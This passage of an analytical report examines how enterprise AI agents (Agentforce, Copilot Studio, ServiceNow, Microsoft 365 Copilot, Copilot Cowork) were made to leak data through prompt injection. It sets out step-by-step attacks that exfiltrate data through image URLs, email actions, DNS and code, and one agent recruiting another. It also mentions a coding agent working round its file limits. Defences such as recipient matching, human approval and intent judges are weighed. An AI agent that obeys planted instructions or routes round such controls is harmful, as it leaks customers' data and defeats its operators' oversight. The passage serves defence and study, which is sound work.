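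The company with the sales agent therefore can't assume its records are safe once it has stopped the 200-record email. Its best rule counted telephone numbers in emails to outside recipients, so it wouldn't apply to the same numbers in a request for an image.

### ForcedLeak and the expired domain

ForcedLeak is an attack on Salesforce Agentforce that the security firm Noma demonstrated in 2025. It began with Web-to-Lead, a feature that puts a form on a company's website and saves each submission in the customer database as a "lead", or possible customer. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* gives the example of conference attendees filling in such forms.

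The attack worked as follows:

1. An outsider submitted the form with instructions to the agent in its text.
2. An employee later asked Agentforce about that lead. The agent read the submission and followed the outsider's instructions as well as the employee's.
3. The agent searched the customer database for other leads' details, such as their email addresses.
4. It put those details into the web address of an image in its answer.
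5. The employee's software requested the image, which delivered the address, and the data inside it, to the server that the outsider had chosen.

As in SearchLeak, the request itself carried the data, so the image didn't have to exist.

Salesforce already had a content security policy to prevent this. Like the browser's list in SearchLeak, it limited which sites could supply images, and an attacker's server would not normally be on it. But Salesforce's list still included a domain whose registration had expired. Noma bought the domain for about $5, according to The Hacker News' *Salesforce Patches Critical ForcedLeak* (2025), and its server then counted as trusted.

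The policy worked as written, although Noma calls this a bypass. Salesforce had approved a domain that later passed to a new owner. A list of approved destinations is reliable only while each domain still belongs to the owner it was approved for.

Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025. Salesforce regained control of the domain and, on 8 September, began enforcing a list of trusted web addresses for Agentforce and its Einstein AI products, according to BeyondMachines' *Critical flaw in Salesforce Agentforce enables data exfiltration through AI agent exploitation*. The list went further than recovering the domain because it also stopped the services behind Agentforce from calling any address outside the list or producing links to one. The list still has to be maintained, because if a company approves a supplier's domain and the supplier lets it lapse, the same trick could work again.

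Planted text can also sit in the database for months until an employee asks about the lead. BeyondMachines therefore advises companies to search their existing leads for suspicious submissions. An old submission with instructions to load an image from Noma's domain would have been harmless after September, but one with instructions to send an email might not have been.

SecurityWeek describes what attackers could have done with the method but does not report a theft. It also notes that Noma had recently raised $100 million for a platform that secures AI agents.

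### PipeLeak and the agent's email action

PipeLeak used the same kind of public form as ForcedLeak but sent the data out by email. Capsule published PipeLeak and ShareLeak on 15 April 2026, about seven months after Salesforce began enforcing its list of trusted addresses.

In Capsule's demonstration, an employee asked an Agentforce agent to review a lead that contained planted instructions. CSO Online reports that the agent called a function that retrieves lead information and then emailed the results outside the company. The list of trusted web addresses had no effect because the agent used an email action its builder had given it and didn't need to open or display a link.

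One submission could release many customers' records. In *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway*, Capsule's chief executive, Paz, said that "the agent would just continue to leak all the CRM" (the customer database). The employee who had asked about the lead saw no sign that any data had left.

Capsule reported hitting no limit, but one may still have existed. The published accounts don't give the size of the test database or the number of records the agent sent, and a small database could have run out before the agent reached a cap. Still, a cap low enough to protect a typical company, such as ten records per email, would probably have shown up in the test.

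### What Salesforce changed after PipeLeak

Salesforce accepted that the prompt injection worked but called the route by which the data left "configuration-specific". It argued that customers could already require a person to approve an agent's actions. Capsule objected that constant approval defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent, and that Salesforce's defaults were insecure.

The complaint about defaults is the stronger of the two because it holds even if approval works perfectly. An optional control protects only the customers who know to turn it on. When Capsule published, Salesforce had issued no CVE or advisory about PipeLeak from which customers could have learned this.

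Salesforce then appears to have changed the default. According to Claw Times, a Salesforce spokesperson told VentureBeat after its article appeared that the company had "remediated the specific scenario described" and that human confirmation was now on by default for agents' email actions. CISO Whisperer also lists Salesforce among the companies that patched their flaws.

The change of default is likely but not certain. The evidence is second-hand, and Claw Times wrongly reported that the ShareLeak patch had failed, but a direct quotation from a company is harder to get wrong. The new default may not apply to agents that customers had already built, so a company with an older agent should check the setting.

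"The specific scenario described" covers only the attack that Capsule showed, and requiring approval for emails does not stop data from leaving by other means. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, September 2026) reported SalesBleed, a set of weaknesses that exposed Agentforce customers' data through prompt injection and the domain name system (DNS).

DNS translates a name, such as a website's, into the numerical address that computers use to connect. A domain's owner can run the server that handles its lookups, and that server receives each name it has to look up. An attacker who owns a domain can therefore receive data as part of a made-up name under it, even if no web page loads and nobody sends an email. A control that inspects only web requests or only emails would miss this.

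Within about 12 months, researchers published three ways to get customer data out of Agentforce: an image request, an email and a DNS lookup.

### Zenity's copy of a customer-service agent

In Copilot Studio, an early fix seems to have targeted the planted text instead of the route by which data left. The security firm Zenity tested a slimmed-down copy of a customer-service agent that the consultancy McKinsey had built on the platform and that Microsoft had presented on its YouTube channel (Sharbat, 2025, *A Copilot Studio Story 2*). Zenity didn't attack McKinsey's own agent. The copy had a file of about ten rows showing which employees looked after which accounts, and a connection to Salesforce for looking up customers.

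The agent started work whenever an email reached its inbox, whoever had sent it. Zenity used this in stages:

- It first got the agent to email back the names of its data sources and tools.
- It then asked for the contents of the account-owner file, using the name it had just learned.
- Finally, it had the agent retrieve customer accounts from Salesforce and email them out. The agent sent dozens of records, as many as would fit in one message.

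The planted text was disguised as a correction to the agent's instructions and gave a new recipient for the agent's email. No employee had to open, click or approve anything.

Sharbat estimates that the agent could leak about 100 rows from a file at a time. At that rate, an attacker would need two emails to steal a list of 200 customers and about 500 to steal a list of 50,000. The size limit on a message would slow a large theft and give the company more chances to notice it, but would barely affect a small one.

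The customer data came from Salesforce and left through a Microsoft agent. Salesforce's later list of trusted addresses governs the output of its own agents, so it would not have stopped this email. A company that has secured Agentforce can still lose the same customer database through an agent it built elsewhere.

Zenity reported the problem on 21 February 2025. Microsoft issued a fix on 24 April, and Zenity confirmed the next day that its attacks no longer worked. Microsoft didn't explain the fix, but Zenity concluded from its tests that Microsoft was mainly using classifiers to filter out the planted text.

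Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* accepts that the fix stopped the attack as Zenity described it, but expects attackers to find other wordings. It is a useful second opinion because its author is openly suspicious of security firms' reports, though he took this one seriously because Microsoft did.

Seven months after the fix, data again left by email in ShareLeak, although the planted text came in through a SharePoint form. Microsoft's filter may not have examined text from such forms, so this doesn't prove that Capsule defeated the filter.

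A filter on incoming text that caught every planted instruction would protect every route out, but the attacker can change the wording it has to recognise. A list of permitted web addresses doesn't depend on the wording, but it protects only the routes that are checked against it. Salesforce's list didn't cover email, and Microsoft's apparent filter left the agent free to email anyone if an instruction got through.

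Sharbat advises companies to specify which addresses can trigger an agent. This suits an agent that works only for employees. A customer-service agent has to read messages from strangers, so its builder would have to restrict what it can retrieve or send.

### A tool that returned more than its name suggested

An agent can leak data through its reply alone. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes a travel-booking agent that the security firm built for a test. The agent stored reservations in SharePoint, with invented names and credit card numbers. Customers could use it to book a trip, get a summary or change a reservation.

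Tenable gave the agent a "get item" action but not "get items", to limit each customer to seeing one reservation at a time. But when a user asked about reservations 23 to 25, the agent ran "get item" once for each and returned all three customers' card details in one message.

The action returned one item per call, as its name suggests. Tenable had assumed that this would limit the agent to one item per conversation, but an agent can call the same tool repeatedly, so a per-call limit does not cap the total number of items it can retrieve.

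Even with a strict limit of one reservation per customer, someone could have entered another customer's reservation number and received that person's card details. The agent needed to check that the reservation belonged to the person asking, but neither "get item" nor the agent's written instructions made it do so.

Tenable's test was only partly a prompt injection, though Tenable presents it as one. When the agent refused a plain request to list its tools, Tenable used a known injection technique to make it list them. Tenable then got the card details simply by asking for them. The person asking was also the agent's user, so the test was not an indirect prompt injection like the one in ShareLeak.

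A connector rule separating SharePoint from Outlook would not have helped, because Tenable's agent could disclose the card numbers without Outlook. A content rule might have worked better than in most of the other cases, because card numbers have a fixed format and the agent printed them in its visible reply. But the rule would have to cover the chat as well as the company's email.

The same agent had permission to update reservations, and Tenable used that permission to change the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0. This was fraud rather than a leak, but the cause was similar. Tenable had meant to let customers change dates and guest numbers, but the permission covered every field in the record.

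Tenable, which sells a product for finding such weaknesses, doesn't report a fix by Microsoft. It recommends that companies split up their data stores and limit which fields an agent can change. Tenable's own agent would have been safer if the card numbers had been stored where it couldn't read them.

### How one ServiceNow agent recruits another

Taking a tool away from an agent may not close a route for data to leave if the agent can ask another agent to use that tool. ServiceNow's Now Assist platform lets agents find each other and share a task, even if nobody has put them in the same workflow. In 2025, the security firm AppOmni showed how an attacker could exploit this feature.

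In the main test, an ordinary user could create support tickets but couldn't read other people's. The user wanted the contents of a restricted ticket, and got them in four steps:

1. The user created a ticket and put instructions in its description.
2. An administrator asked an agent that categorises tickets to process it. The planted text told the agent to copy the restricted ticket's description into the user's ticket, and to look for another agent if it couldn't do this alone.
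3. ServiceNow's software found a second agent that could read, create and update records.
4. The second agent copied the restricted text into the user's ticket, where the user could read it.

ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout the attack. AppOmni calls the attack "second-order" because one person stores the instructions and an agent later follows them with another person's access rights.

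The second agent added more powerful tools, but the wider access came from the administrator, whose rights both agents used by default. Delegation gave no protection because the administrator could open everything involved. The user was malicious, and both agents were ordinary ones that came with the product. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* instead describes malicious agents with few privileges recruiting agents with more, which could lead a company to look for the wrong thing.

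The agent copied the restricted text from one record to another within ServiceNow, so a DLP system that watched email, web traffic and laptops would have had nothing to inspect. An outsider might be able to use the same method if a company lets customers create tickets and read the replies. AppOmni also had agents email data to an outside address in a test system with email enabled. In other tests, it tricked an agent into giving a user the administrator role.

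Three default settings made the recruitment possible. The available language models supported it, agents published to the same channel automatically joined the same team, and each agent was visible to its teammates. AppOmni says companies often don't realise their agents are grouped this way.

ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation to make this clearer. Aaron Costello, who did the research, agreed that "it isn't a bug in the AI", as quoted in The Hacker News' *ServiceNow AI Agents Can Be Tricked* (2025), but he found it alarming for that reason. AppOmni recommends putting agents in separate teams, so that an agent that reads strangers' text can't recruit one that changes records or sends email. AppOmni also promotes its own monitoring product in the same article.

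Agents can also get around a restriction on their own. Capsule told VentureBeat that a coding agent, whose developers had limited the files it could open, worked out another path to the same data. Capsule didn't name the product, so outsiders can't check the account.

### ReLeak's three independent routes

ReLeak is security research, and there is no evidence that criminals have used it. A TechRadar headline of 5 December 2026 caused confusion by referring to a "new ReLeak campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims". The article under that headline, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026), reports no real-world abuse. The "hackers" were researchers at Cato AI Labs, part of a company that sells network security. Cato said it knew of no affected customers.

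Researchers used AI agents to write and test malicious emails against Microsoft 365 Copilot. The attack took effect when Copilot processed the email during an ordinary request, even if the employee hadn't opened the email or clicked a link. Copilot could then collect anything the employee had access to.

Infosecurity Magazine describes three ways in which the data could then leave:

- **Images.** Copilot put the data in an image's web address, and Bing fetched the image from the attacker's server.
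- **Documents.** Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link, and Microsoft's background services opened the link.
- **Code.** Copilot ran a Python program that sent the data to an outside server.

The first two routes relied on Microsoft services working normally. The browser restricted loading images from unknown sites, but Fadilpašić reports that the restriction didn't cover other Microsoft services. The earlier SearchLeak attack had also sent data out through Bing. Nobody had approved the code route, however. Punto Informatico notes that Microsoft's documentation said the code-execution environment blocked outgoing traffic, and the researchers found ways around the block.

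Cato reported the three flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Microsoft closed the code route on 17 September, the document route on 11 November and the image route on 15 November. Each route worked without the others, so for almost two months after the first fix, an attacker who knew either of the other two could still have taken the same data.

Suppose that a company has a control on each of three routes, that each control stops 90% of attempts, and that the controls fail independently. An attacker who tries every route once succeeds at least once with probability

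1 − 0.9<sup>3</sup> = 0.271

If the company closes one route completely, an attacker's chance of getting the data out falls to 1 − 0.9<sup>2</sup> = 0.19. The fix is worth having, but the attacker still succeeds almost one time in five. These numbers are invented, and real controls may well fail together, for instance if they all rely on the same detector.

The researchers didn't demonstrate all three routes in a single attack. Several of them had found EchoLeak, the 2025 flaw in the same product, and they complained that Microsoft had made too little progress since. As Copilot gains more ways to act, they wrote, "that familiar weakness gains more ways out". The patches are evidence that Microsoft responds to reports, but the researchers' point about new features is fair, because an assistant that couldn't run code or create files would have had only the image route.

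### Flaw or configuration

The vendors responded differently to similar problems. Microsoft fixed the flaw used in Zenity's attack and paid for the report, although the agent's builder had chosen to let anyone's email trigger the agent. Salesforce called the route PipeLeak used to send data out a matter of configuration, then reportedly changed the default. ServiceNow said its agents were working as intended and edited its documentation.

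If a vendor accepts that its product has a flaw, it can fix the product for everyone, and customers can track the flaw by its CVE. If the vendor calls the problem a configuration issue, each customer has to learn about it and change its own settings. Columbus warns that security chiefs would then carry the risk alone.

Vendors can reasonably reply that customers choose their agents' tools, and that a platform banning email to strangers would be useless for answering enquiries. ServiceNow's customers may want agents that cooperate without someone planning each handover. A vendor can't make every combination of tools safe without removing features customers bought the product for.

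The argument is much weaker when the risky setting is the default. A customer chooses to connect an email tool, but if their agents joined a team automatically, they made no such choice and may not know the team exists.

By this standard, ForcedLeak was plainly Salesforce's flaw, since the expired domain was on Salesforce's own list. Salesforce and the customer shared responsibility for PipeLeak, because the customer chose to let the agent use email and Salesforce chose to leave approval off. ServiceNow bears much of the responsibility for the recruitment problem, which depended on three ServiceNow defaults. Tenable's leak was mostly the builder's mistake, although a builder could easily misunderstand what "get item" would allow.

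### Routes, fixes and gaps

The last column shows what the fix did not cover. In the Tenable and ServiceNow rows, the vendor is not known to have changed the product, so the original route stays open until the customer closes it.

| Case | Route used | Control in place | Fix | Route left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForcedLeak, Agentforce | Image request to an expired domain | List of sites allowed to supply images | Salesforce recovered the domain and enforced a list of trusted addresses | The agent's email action |
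| PipeLeak, Agentforce | The agent's email action | List of trusted addresses; optional human approval | Salesforce "remediated the specific scenario" and reportedly turned on approval for agent emails | Routes other than email, such as the DNS lookups in SalesBleed |
| Zenity's test, Copilot Studio | The agent's email action | None that stopped the attack | Microsoft apparently filtered the planted text | Email, which ShareLeak used again |
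| Tenable's test, Copilot Studio | The agent's chat reply | Written instructions; an action that returns one record per call | None reported | The chat reply |
| AppOmni's test, ServiceNow | A ticket the attacker could read; email in another test | Access rules; protection against prompt injection | ServiceNow updated its documentation | Both routes, unless the customer changes its settings |
| ReLeak, code | A program that contacted an outside server | Block on outgoing traffic | Microsoft patched it on 17 September 2026 | Documents and images |
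| ReLeak, documents | Microsoft's background services | Protection against prompt injection | Microsoft patched it on 11 November 2026 | Images, for four more days |
| ReLeak, images | Bing's image fetching | Browser restriction on images; protection against prompt injection | Microsoft patched it on 15 November 2026 | None publicly reported |

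## Limiting and checking each action

In ShareLeak, PipeLeak and Zenity's test, data left the company when an agent called an email tool. A company can set fixed limits on such calls, ask a person to approve them, or have software judge whether each one fits the task. Fixed limits don't depend on anyone recognising an attack. The other two options are more flexible, but they work only if the person or software detects that something is wrong.

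### Fixed limits

In security, least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires. *ACP, Agents and the Move Toward Capability-Level Governance* (Nakhaei, 2026) gives the example of a connector with 30 operations. An application might need only two of them, to retrieve a customer and to list that customer's orders. If an agent can use all 30, an attacker can try to use planted text to make it run the other 28, which might include deleting records.

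The table compares five fixed limits. The third column is an inference from how each attack worked, not the result of a test.

| Limit | What it reads | Reported case it would have stopped | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer tools | The tool or action | ShareLeak, if the agent had no email action | Every tool that remains | Staff do that part of the job |
| One customer's record per task | The record and who is asking for it | Tenable's travel agent | That one record | Questions about several customers |
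| Cap on volume | A running count | None outright, though PipeLeak would have been smaller | Slow theft | The agent stops on busy days |
| Approved recipients | The address | ShareLeak, PipeLeak and Zenity's test | Data that leaves when someone opens the message | Replies to new enquirers |
| Separate agents for reading and sending | Which agent makes the call | The ServiceNow recruitment attack | Whatever text passes between them | Less flexible replies |

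Limiting the agent to one record reduces the damage from each successful attack, even if it doesn't make success any less likely. The expected number of records lost is

E = n × s × k

The expected loss is at most n × s × k records, where n is the number of attempts, s is the chance that each one succeeds and k is the most records that one success can release. If 200 form submissions each have a 0.5% chance of success and each success releases 200 records, the expected loss is 200 records. Limiting each success to one record reduces the expected loss to one.

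Ordinary software has to enforce this limit, because a prompt can make the model ignore an instruction. Limiting each call isn't enough either, as Tenable found with its travel agent. The sales agent's software could instead look up the customer before the model starts work and give the model only that customer's record.

It could also tie the recipient to the record. If e(r) is the email address on file for record r, the software would send an email containing r to recipient q only if

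q = e(r)

A stranger who entered their own address in the form would match no record, so the agent would have nothing to leak. If they entered a customer's address instead, any reply would go to that customer. The rule therefore stops the 200-record email without examining the planted text, and genuine customers would still get their answers.

The rule works only if the agent cannot change the address on file and keeps no notes about other customers from earlier tasks. If it could change the address, planted text could have it do so and then send the record to the new address. Even when both conditions are met, a stranger might get the agent to send a customer a misleading message from the company's account, which would leak no data but could help with a fraud.

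The main drawback is that customers with unusual requests would have to wait for an employee, for example if they have changed their email address or want a record sent to their accountant.

A volume cap is easier to add to an existing agent. It has to count records across messages, since an attacker can split a large theft into many small emails. Suppose the sales agent normally discloses 40 records a day and the company caps it at 60. An attacker who used all the spare capacity would need 10 days to take 200 records. That gives the company time to notice the theft, but the cap wouldn't protect the 20 customers whose records are taken on the first day.

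One agent can read the public form without access to customer data, while a separate agent looks up records and sends email. This separation works only if the first agent passes on very little, such as one of eight enquiry types and an order number whose format the software can check. A free-text summary can contain the planted instructions, which would then reach the second agent. But a fixed list of enquiry types makes the replies less useful, because the second agent never sees what the customer wrote.

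### Copilot Cowork and messages to oneself

The simplest recipient limit for an agent that serves only employees is to forbid it from emailing anyone outside the company. *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* recommends this for Copilot Studio agents that SharePoint forms can trigger, and this limit would have stopped Capsule's email. Data can still get out under an even tighter limit, as Copilot Cowork shows.

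Cowork is a Microsoft 365 assistant that sends email, posts in Teams and edits files with its user's permissions. Microsoft's documentation said it would ask before sending an email or posting a message. The security firm PromptArmor found that it didn't ask when the recipient was the user, and that users couldn't change this. PromptArmor published its demonstration as *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, which Willison discussed on 26 May 2026. The attack had five steps:

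1. The user uploaded a "skill", a file that tells Cowork how to do a type of task. Planted instructions took up five of its 81 lines.
2. The user asked for a review of the week's work, and Cowork used the skill.
3. Following the planted lines, Cowork retrieved download links for the user's files. Anyone with one of these links could download the file without signing in.
4. Cowork put the links inside the web addresses of images and sent the user a Teams message containing those images.
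5. The user opened the message. Teams requested the images, which delivered the download links to the attacker's server.

The attack worked in all five trials. It also worked when PromptArmor selected Claude Opus 4.7, which searched more thoroughly and leaked more documents than the automatic setting. Five trials are too few to estimate a precise success rate, and PromptArmor, which ran the demonstration, sells monitoring of AI products. But the result shows that the exemption for messages to oneself was unsafe.

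Only the user received the message, so a check on its recipient would have allowed it. The images had their own destinations, which the exemption ignored. A recipient limit therefore has to cover every web address in a message as well as the "to" field. Removing images from messages that agents write would have stopped this attack. Some chat programs also fetch a preview of any link, so links need the same treatment.

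The same gap affects the sales agent. An email sent only to the right customer could still contain an image whose web address included the customer's record, and opening the email would send that record to the attacker.

PromptArmor suggests blocking file downloads from sensitive SharePoint sites, which stops Cowork from getting the download links. But employees can then view those files only in a browser, and can't print them, synchronise them or open them in Word or Excel. Restricting what agents' messages may contain would be less disruptive, though a customer may not be able to make that change to Cowork.

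### Microsoft's default-deny connector policies

Microsoft's newer connector rules, which block everything an administrator hasn't approved, are called advanced connector policies. A company shouldn't assume that they are available.

Microsoft announced the policies' general availability in its June 2026 update on the Power Platform. The customer notice, which itelio reproduces, gave the release date as 4 June. In a later addition to the notice, Microsoft says it has disabled the feature and will announce a new date. The addition is undated and gives no reason, and Microsoft doesn't appear to have announced one since. Nakhaei discussed the policies in October as the direction governance was taking, but that doesn't establish that customers could use them.

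The notice also leaves unclear whether Microsoft stopped enforcing policies that customers had already set up. This matters most for companies that tried "ACP-only mode", in which the platform ignores the older data policies. If Microsoft then stopped enforcing the new policies, those companies could have had neither set in force. An administrator can look for "Applied" or "Not applied" at the top of the policy panel, then have a test agent call a forbidden action, which is a more reliable check.

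Microsoft's *Advanced connector policies (preview)*, documentation from April 2026, describes policies designed to control which connectors an agent can use and which actions it can take with each. An administrator could let an agent read mail but not send it, which the older policies don't allow for Outlook. The new policies don't check the message, its recipient or the number of records in it.

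They would have stopped ShareLeak only if the administrator had removed SharePoint access or Outlook's "send" action, and the sales agent needs both.

"Default-deny" also has exceptions:

- When an administrator creates a policy for a group of environments, the connectors that older policies couldn't block start out as allowed. These include SharePoint and Outlook.
- Administrators can block those connectors only in what Microsoft calls Managed Environments.
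- The policies don't cover custom connectors or HTTP connectors, which can contact web services directly. Administrators still need the older policies for these.
- For a server that uses the Model Context Protocol, an administrator can block the whole server but not a single tool on it.

The older policies remain the fallback. According to Microsoft's *Data policies*, changes to them usually take full effect within an hour but can take 24 hours in the largest organisations. This delay makes them a poor way to stop an agent that is already leaking data.

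### Human approval

Salesforce recommended human approval as a remedy for PipeLeak, but Capsule's Paz objected that an agent that needs approval for every operation is "not really an agent".

Paz is right about requiring approval for every action, but a company can require it for only some. Salesforce's reported new default requires approval for emails, and the agent can still read enquiries, search records and draft replies by itself. If the sales agent drafts 100 replies a day and an employee takes 30 seconds to approve each one, approval takes 50 minutes. Writing the replies from scratch at five minutes each would take more than eight hours. Capsule's stronger argument is that the employee may no longer be paying attention by the hundredth email.

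The best data on this come from coding agents, which ask permission to run commands and change files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for harmless commands, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless.

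Anthropic also ran a more direct test, which the website Hyrax summarises. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced an ordinary prompt with a dangerous command. Only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) caught it. The catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic used these results to justify approving actions automatically by default, so it had an interest in a low catch rate. Paid testers may also be less careful than employees protecting their own customers. Even so, the true rate would have to be far higher for approval to look like a dependable control.

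People did better in an independent experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without professional software backgrounds. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The experiment compared three designs:

| Design | Unrequested actions that went ahead |
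|---|---|
| The user approves each action | About 40% |
| A model reviews each action | About 46% |
| The user sets rules in advance | About 60% |

The rules let users choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private information. Users chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. Users had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under this design. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but they didn't reliably save time once Yan included setup time.

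Yan's participants may have done better than Anthropic's because seven of the 18 actions were bad, and a user soon learns to look for problems that common. An employee who approves the sales agent's emails might see thousands of good ones before the first attack. Yan's study also tested an agent that overstepped on its own rather than one following planted text, which an attacker might disguise more carefully.

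Studies of software users suggest that what the prompts say also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of mishaps with agents and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had turned on automatic approval, in 31 the prompt didn't explain what the command would do, and some involved both. Because the paper examined only mishaps, it can't show how often approval succeeds.

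*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that people may keep approving an agent's actions because they are tired or under pressure to deliver, without trusting it any more than before. Software that learns from past approvals could therefore wrongly treat them as a sign of trust. The paper recommends showing whether an action can be undone. By that standard, an email to an outsider deserves more attention than a change to a draft.

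A company can use these findings to ask employees for approval less often and give them more detail when it does. For the sales agent, it could require approval only if an email contains more than one customer's record or goes to an address that doesn't match the record. The approval request could read, "This email contains 200 customers' records and goes to an address we have never used." An employee would be much more likely to reject that request than the hundredth routine request to send a reply.

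Another option is for the user to approve a whole plan at once instead of each step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that do this. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that they read plans more carefully than individual prompts, though they will have rejected some because of the quality of the work, not its safety. A plan is also too general to show whether a particular disclosure is allowed. "Look up the customer and reply" describes both the customer reply and the 200-record email, so the software would still have to check the recipient and the records.

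Users can also turn off approval after their company has chosen it. Since late 2026, some Microsoft 365 Copilot connectors have been able to create, change and delete data in other companies' services. According to KBY Technologies' *Copilot Federated Connectors Write and Delete Data*, Copilot first shows the user each action and its inputs. But the user can choose "Always allow", and administrators have no separate switch for actions that change data. KBY objects that this leaves the strongest safeguard under the user's control rather than the company's.

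PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026) advises companies to prohibit the similar "Don't ask again" option when Cowork sends messages or changes files. The advice is sensible, but it would not have prevented PromptArmor's own attack, because Cowork never asked for approval before sending messages to its own user.

### Automated judges of intent

Automated judges are meant to review actions as a careful human approver would, without getting tired. Capsule's product uses small language models trained to assess every tool call before it runs. It can connect to the external check in Copilot Studio.

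Elia Zaitsev, chief technology officer of the security company CrowdStrike, disagrees. "Intent analysis will sometimes work. Intent analysis cannot always work", he told VentureBeat. He thinks observing what an agent did is a solvable problem, but working out its intent is not. CrowdStrike's Falcon software records which programs an agent starts on a computer and what they do.

The disagreement is partly about different products. Falcon suits a coding agent on an employee's laptop, where it can monitor each program that runs. The agent in ShareLeak ran in Microsoft's cloud, so software on the company's laptops could have observed little of what it did. Software that observes an email only after delivery also can't stop it.

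CrowdStrike doesn't object to checking actions in advance, since its own product for Copilot Studio does this. The product focuses narrowly on the tool's name and inputs, which fits Zaitsev's view that actions are easier to judge than motives. The 200-record email supports his view, because a simple rule can block it without anyone having to work out what the agent was trying to do.

Capsule's approach helps more when the action looks normal, such as sending one customer's record to an accountant. A judge that reads the earlier steps could find that the request came from the web form, not an employee. Capsule also describes attacks that spread instructions over several harmless-looking messages, which checking each message separately would miss. But the judge is also a language model reading text that an attacker may have written, so the attacker can try to mislead it too.

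### "Intent-aware" DLP

Some vendors now sell this kind of judgement as DLP. Help Net Security's *Bedrock Data enhances AI agent governance with intent-aware DLP* describes a product announced in November 2026. The vendor says it infers the business purpose behind a user's request, compares the agent's actions with that purpose and the company's policy, and can alert staff, mask data or block the action. It also looks for combinations of data that build up during a session, such as a name, a date of birth and a diagnosis, and can mask one of those items.

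Tracking a whole session is useful because many content rules examine one message at a time. Inferring a user's purpose is harder for an agent like the sales agent, which gets no task from an employee and receives requests only from whoever filled in the form. If the software took that person's wishes as the purpose, sending 200 records could match it exactly. The software would have to use the company's standing instructions instead. A buyer should ask how the product handles agents that start automatically and whether it supports the buyer's platform, since the announcement names neither Copilot Studio nor Agentforce.

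Microsoft makes a similar claim for Defender, which it says evaluates the "intent and destination" of each action in Copilot Studio. In one of its scenarios, an employee hides instructions in a SharePoint document. These lead a document-summarising agent to open a file the employee couldn't access and try to email its contents to an outside address, but Defender blocks the email. In another, someone questions a public chatbot to find out which tools and data it has, and Defender blocks the tool calls that follow. Microsoft presents these as illustrations and gives no rate of missed attacks or false alarms.

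### How well the judges perform

Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model decides whether an action can run without asking the user, has more published results than most such checks. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that, in Anthropic's early figures, the model missed 17% of real actions in which the agent had overstepped and wrongly flagged 0.4% of ordinary ones. In Anthropic's later test with dangerous commands, the model blocked 937 of the 1,053 that the testers saw, or 89%.

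Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much worse result from an outside test, in which auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions across 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios about managing software systems. Many of the missed actions were file edits that never went through the judge, so a better judge would not have caught them.

| Test | Who ran it | Unwanted actions that got through |
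|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands placed in coding sessions | Anthropic | 11% |
| Real cases of a coding agent overstepping | Anthropic | 17% |
| Everyday actions the user hadn't requested | Yan | About 46% |
| Ambiguous tasks on software systems | Outside testers | 81% |

The rates vary widely mainly because the tests differ in difficulty. A command that would destroy a system is easier to recognise than an action that might have been acceptable if the user had phrased the request differently. Yan's experiment also used its own review design, not Claude Code. None of the four tests measured whether a judge would stop an agent from emailing customer records in response to planted text, so a company can't use any of these rates to predict how well a judge would work for its sales agent.

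Detectors generally do much worse against attackers who study them and adapt than against a fixed set of test cases.

A false-alarm rate of 0.4% is low, but it would still mean about 4,000 false alarms per million harmless tool calls. There is less information about delay. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* mentions a possible "small impact" on cost and response time, and Bedrock Data promises "minimal latency", but neither gives a figure. A company using Copilot Studio needs to know the delay because its external checker has one second to reply. The company should measure the slowest replies as well as the average, using emails as long as the ones it most wants to stop.

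In Anthropic's comparison, the judge outperformed a tired person, 89% to 13.6%, but Anthropic cautioned that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems. The sales agent's company could use both. Software would enforce the match between record and recipient, and a judge could screen the replies that pass for anything else unusual. A request to send a record to an accountant would fail the match and go to an employee, who could telephone the customer before approving it.

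## Tracking data from source to recipient

Software can match a record to its recipient only if it can identify which records an email contains. This is easy when the software has given the model a single record, but much harder when an agent has searched the whole customer list and summarised the results. Information-flow control labels data at its source, carries the labels through every step and checks them before the data reaches an outbound tool. The labels don't depend on wording, so an attacker can't get past the check by having the agent encode the telephone numbers or split the list across 23 emails.

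### How labels combine

The approach goes back to Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). In her model, every piece of data has a security class, and a fixed relation defines which classes of data may flow into which others. A result computed from two inputs gets the least restrictive class that is at least as strict as both inputs' classes. Because the classes form a lattice, such a class exists for every pair.

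Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply this to agents with two kinds of label. One records how secret the data is, and the other records whether an outsider could have influenced it. The simplest version has two levels of each:

public ⊑ confidential

trusted ⊑ untrusted

The symbol ⊑ means "is no stricter than", and ⊔ combines two labels by taking the stricter level of each kind. In the sales agent's case, the form is untrusted but public, and the customer list is trusted but confidential. A draft email based on both inherits the stricter half of each label:

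(untrusted, public) ⊔ (trusted, confidential) = (untrusted, confidential)

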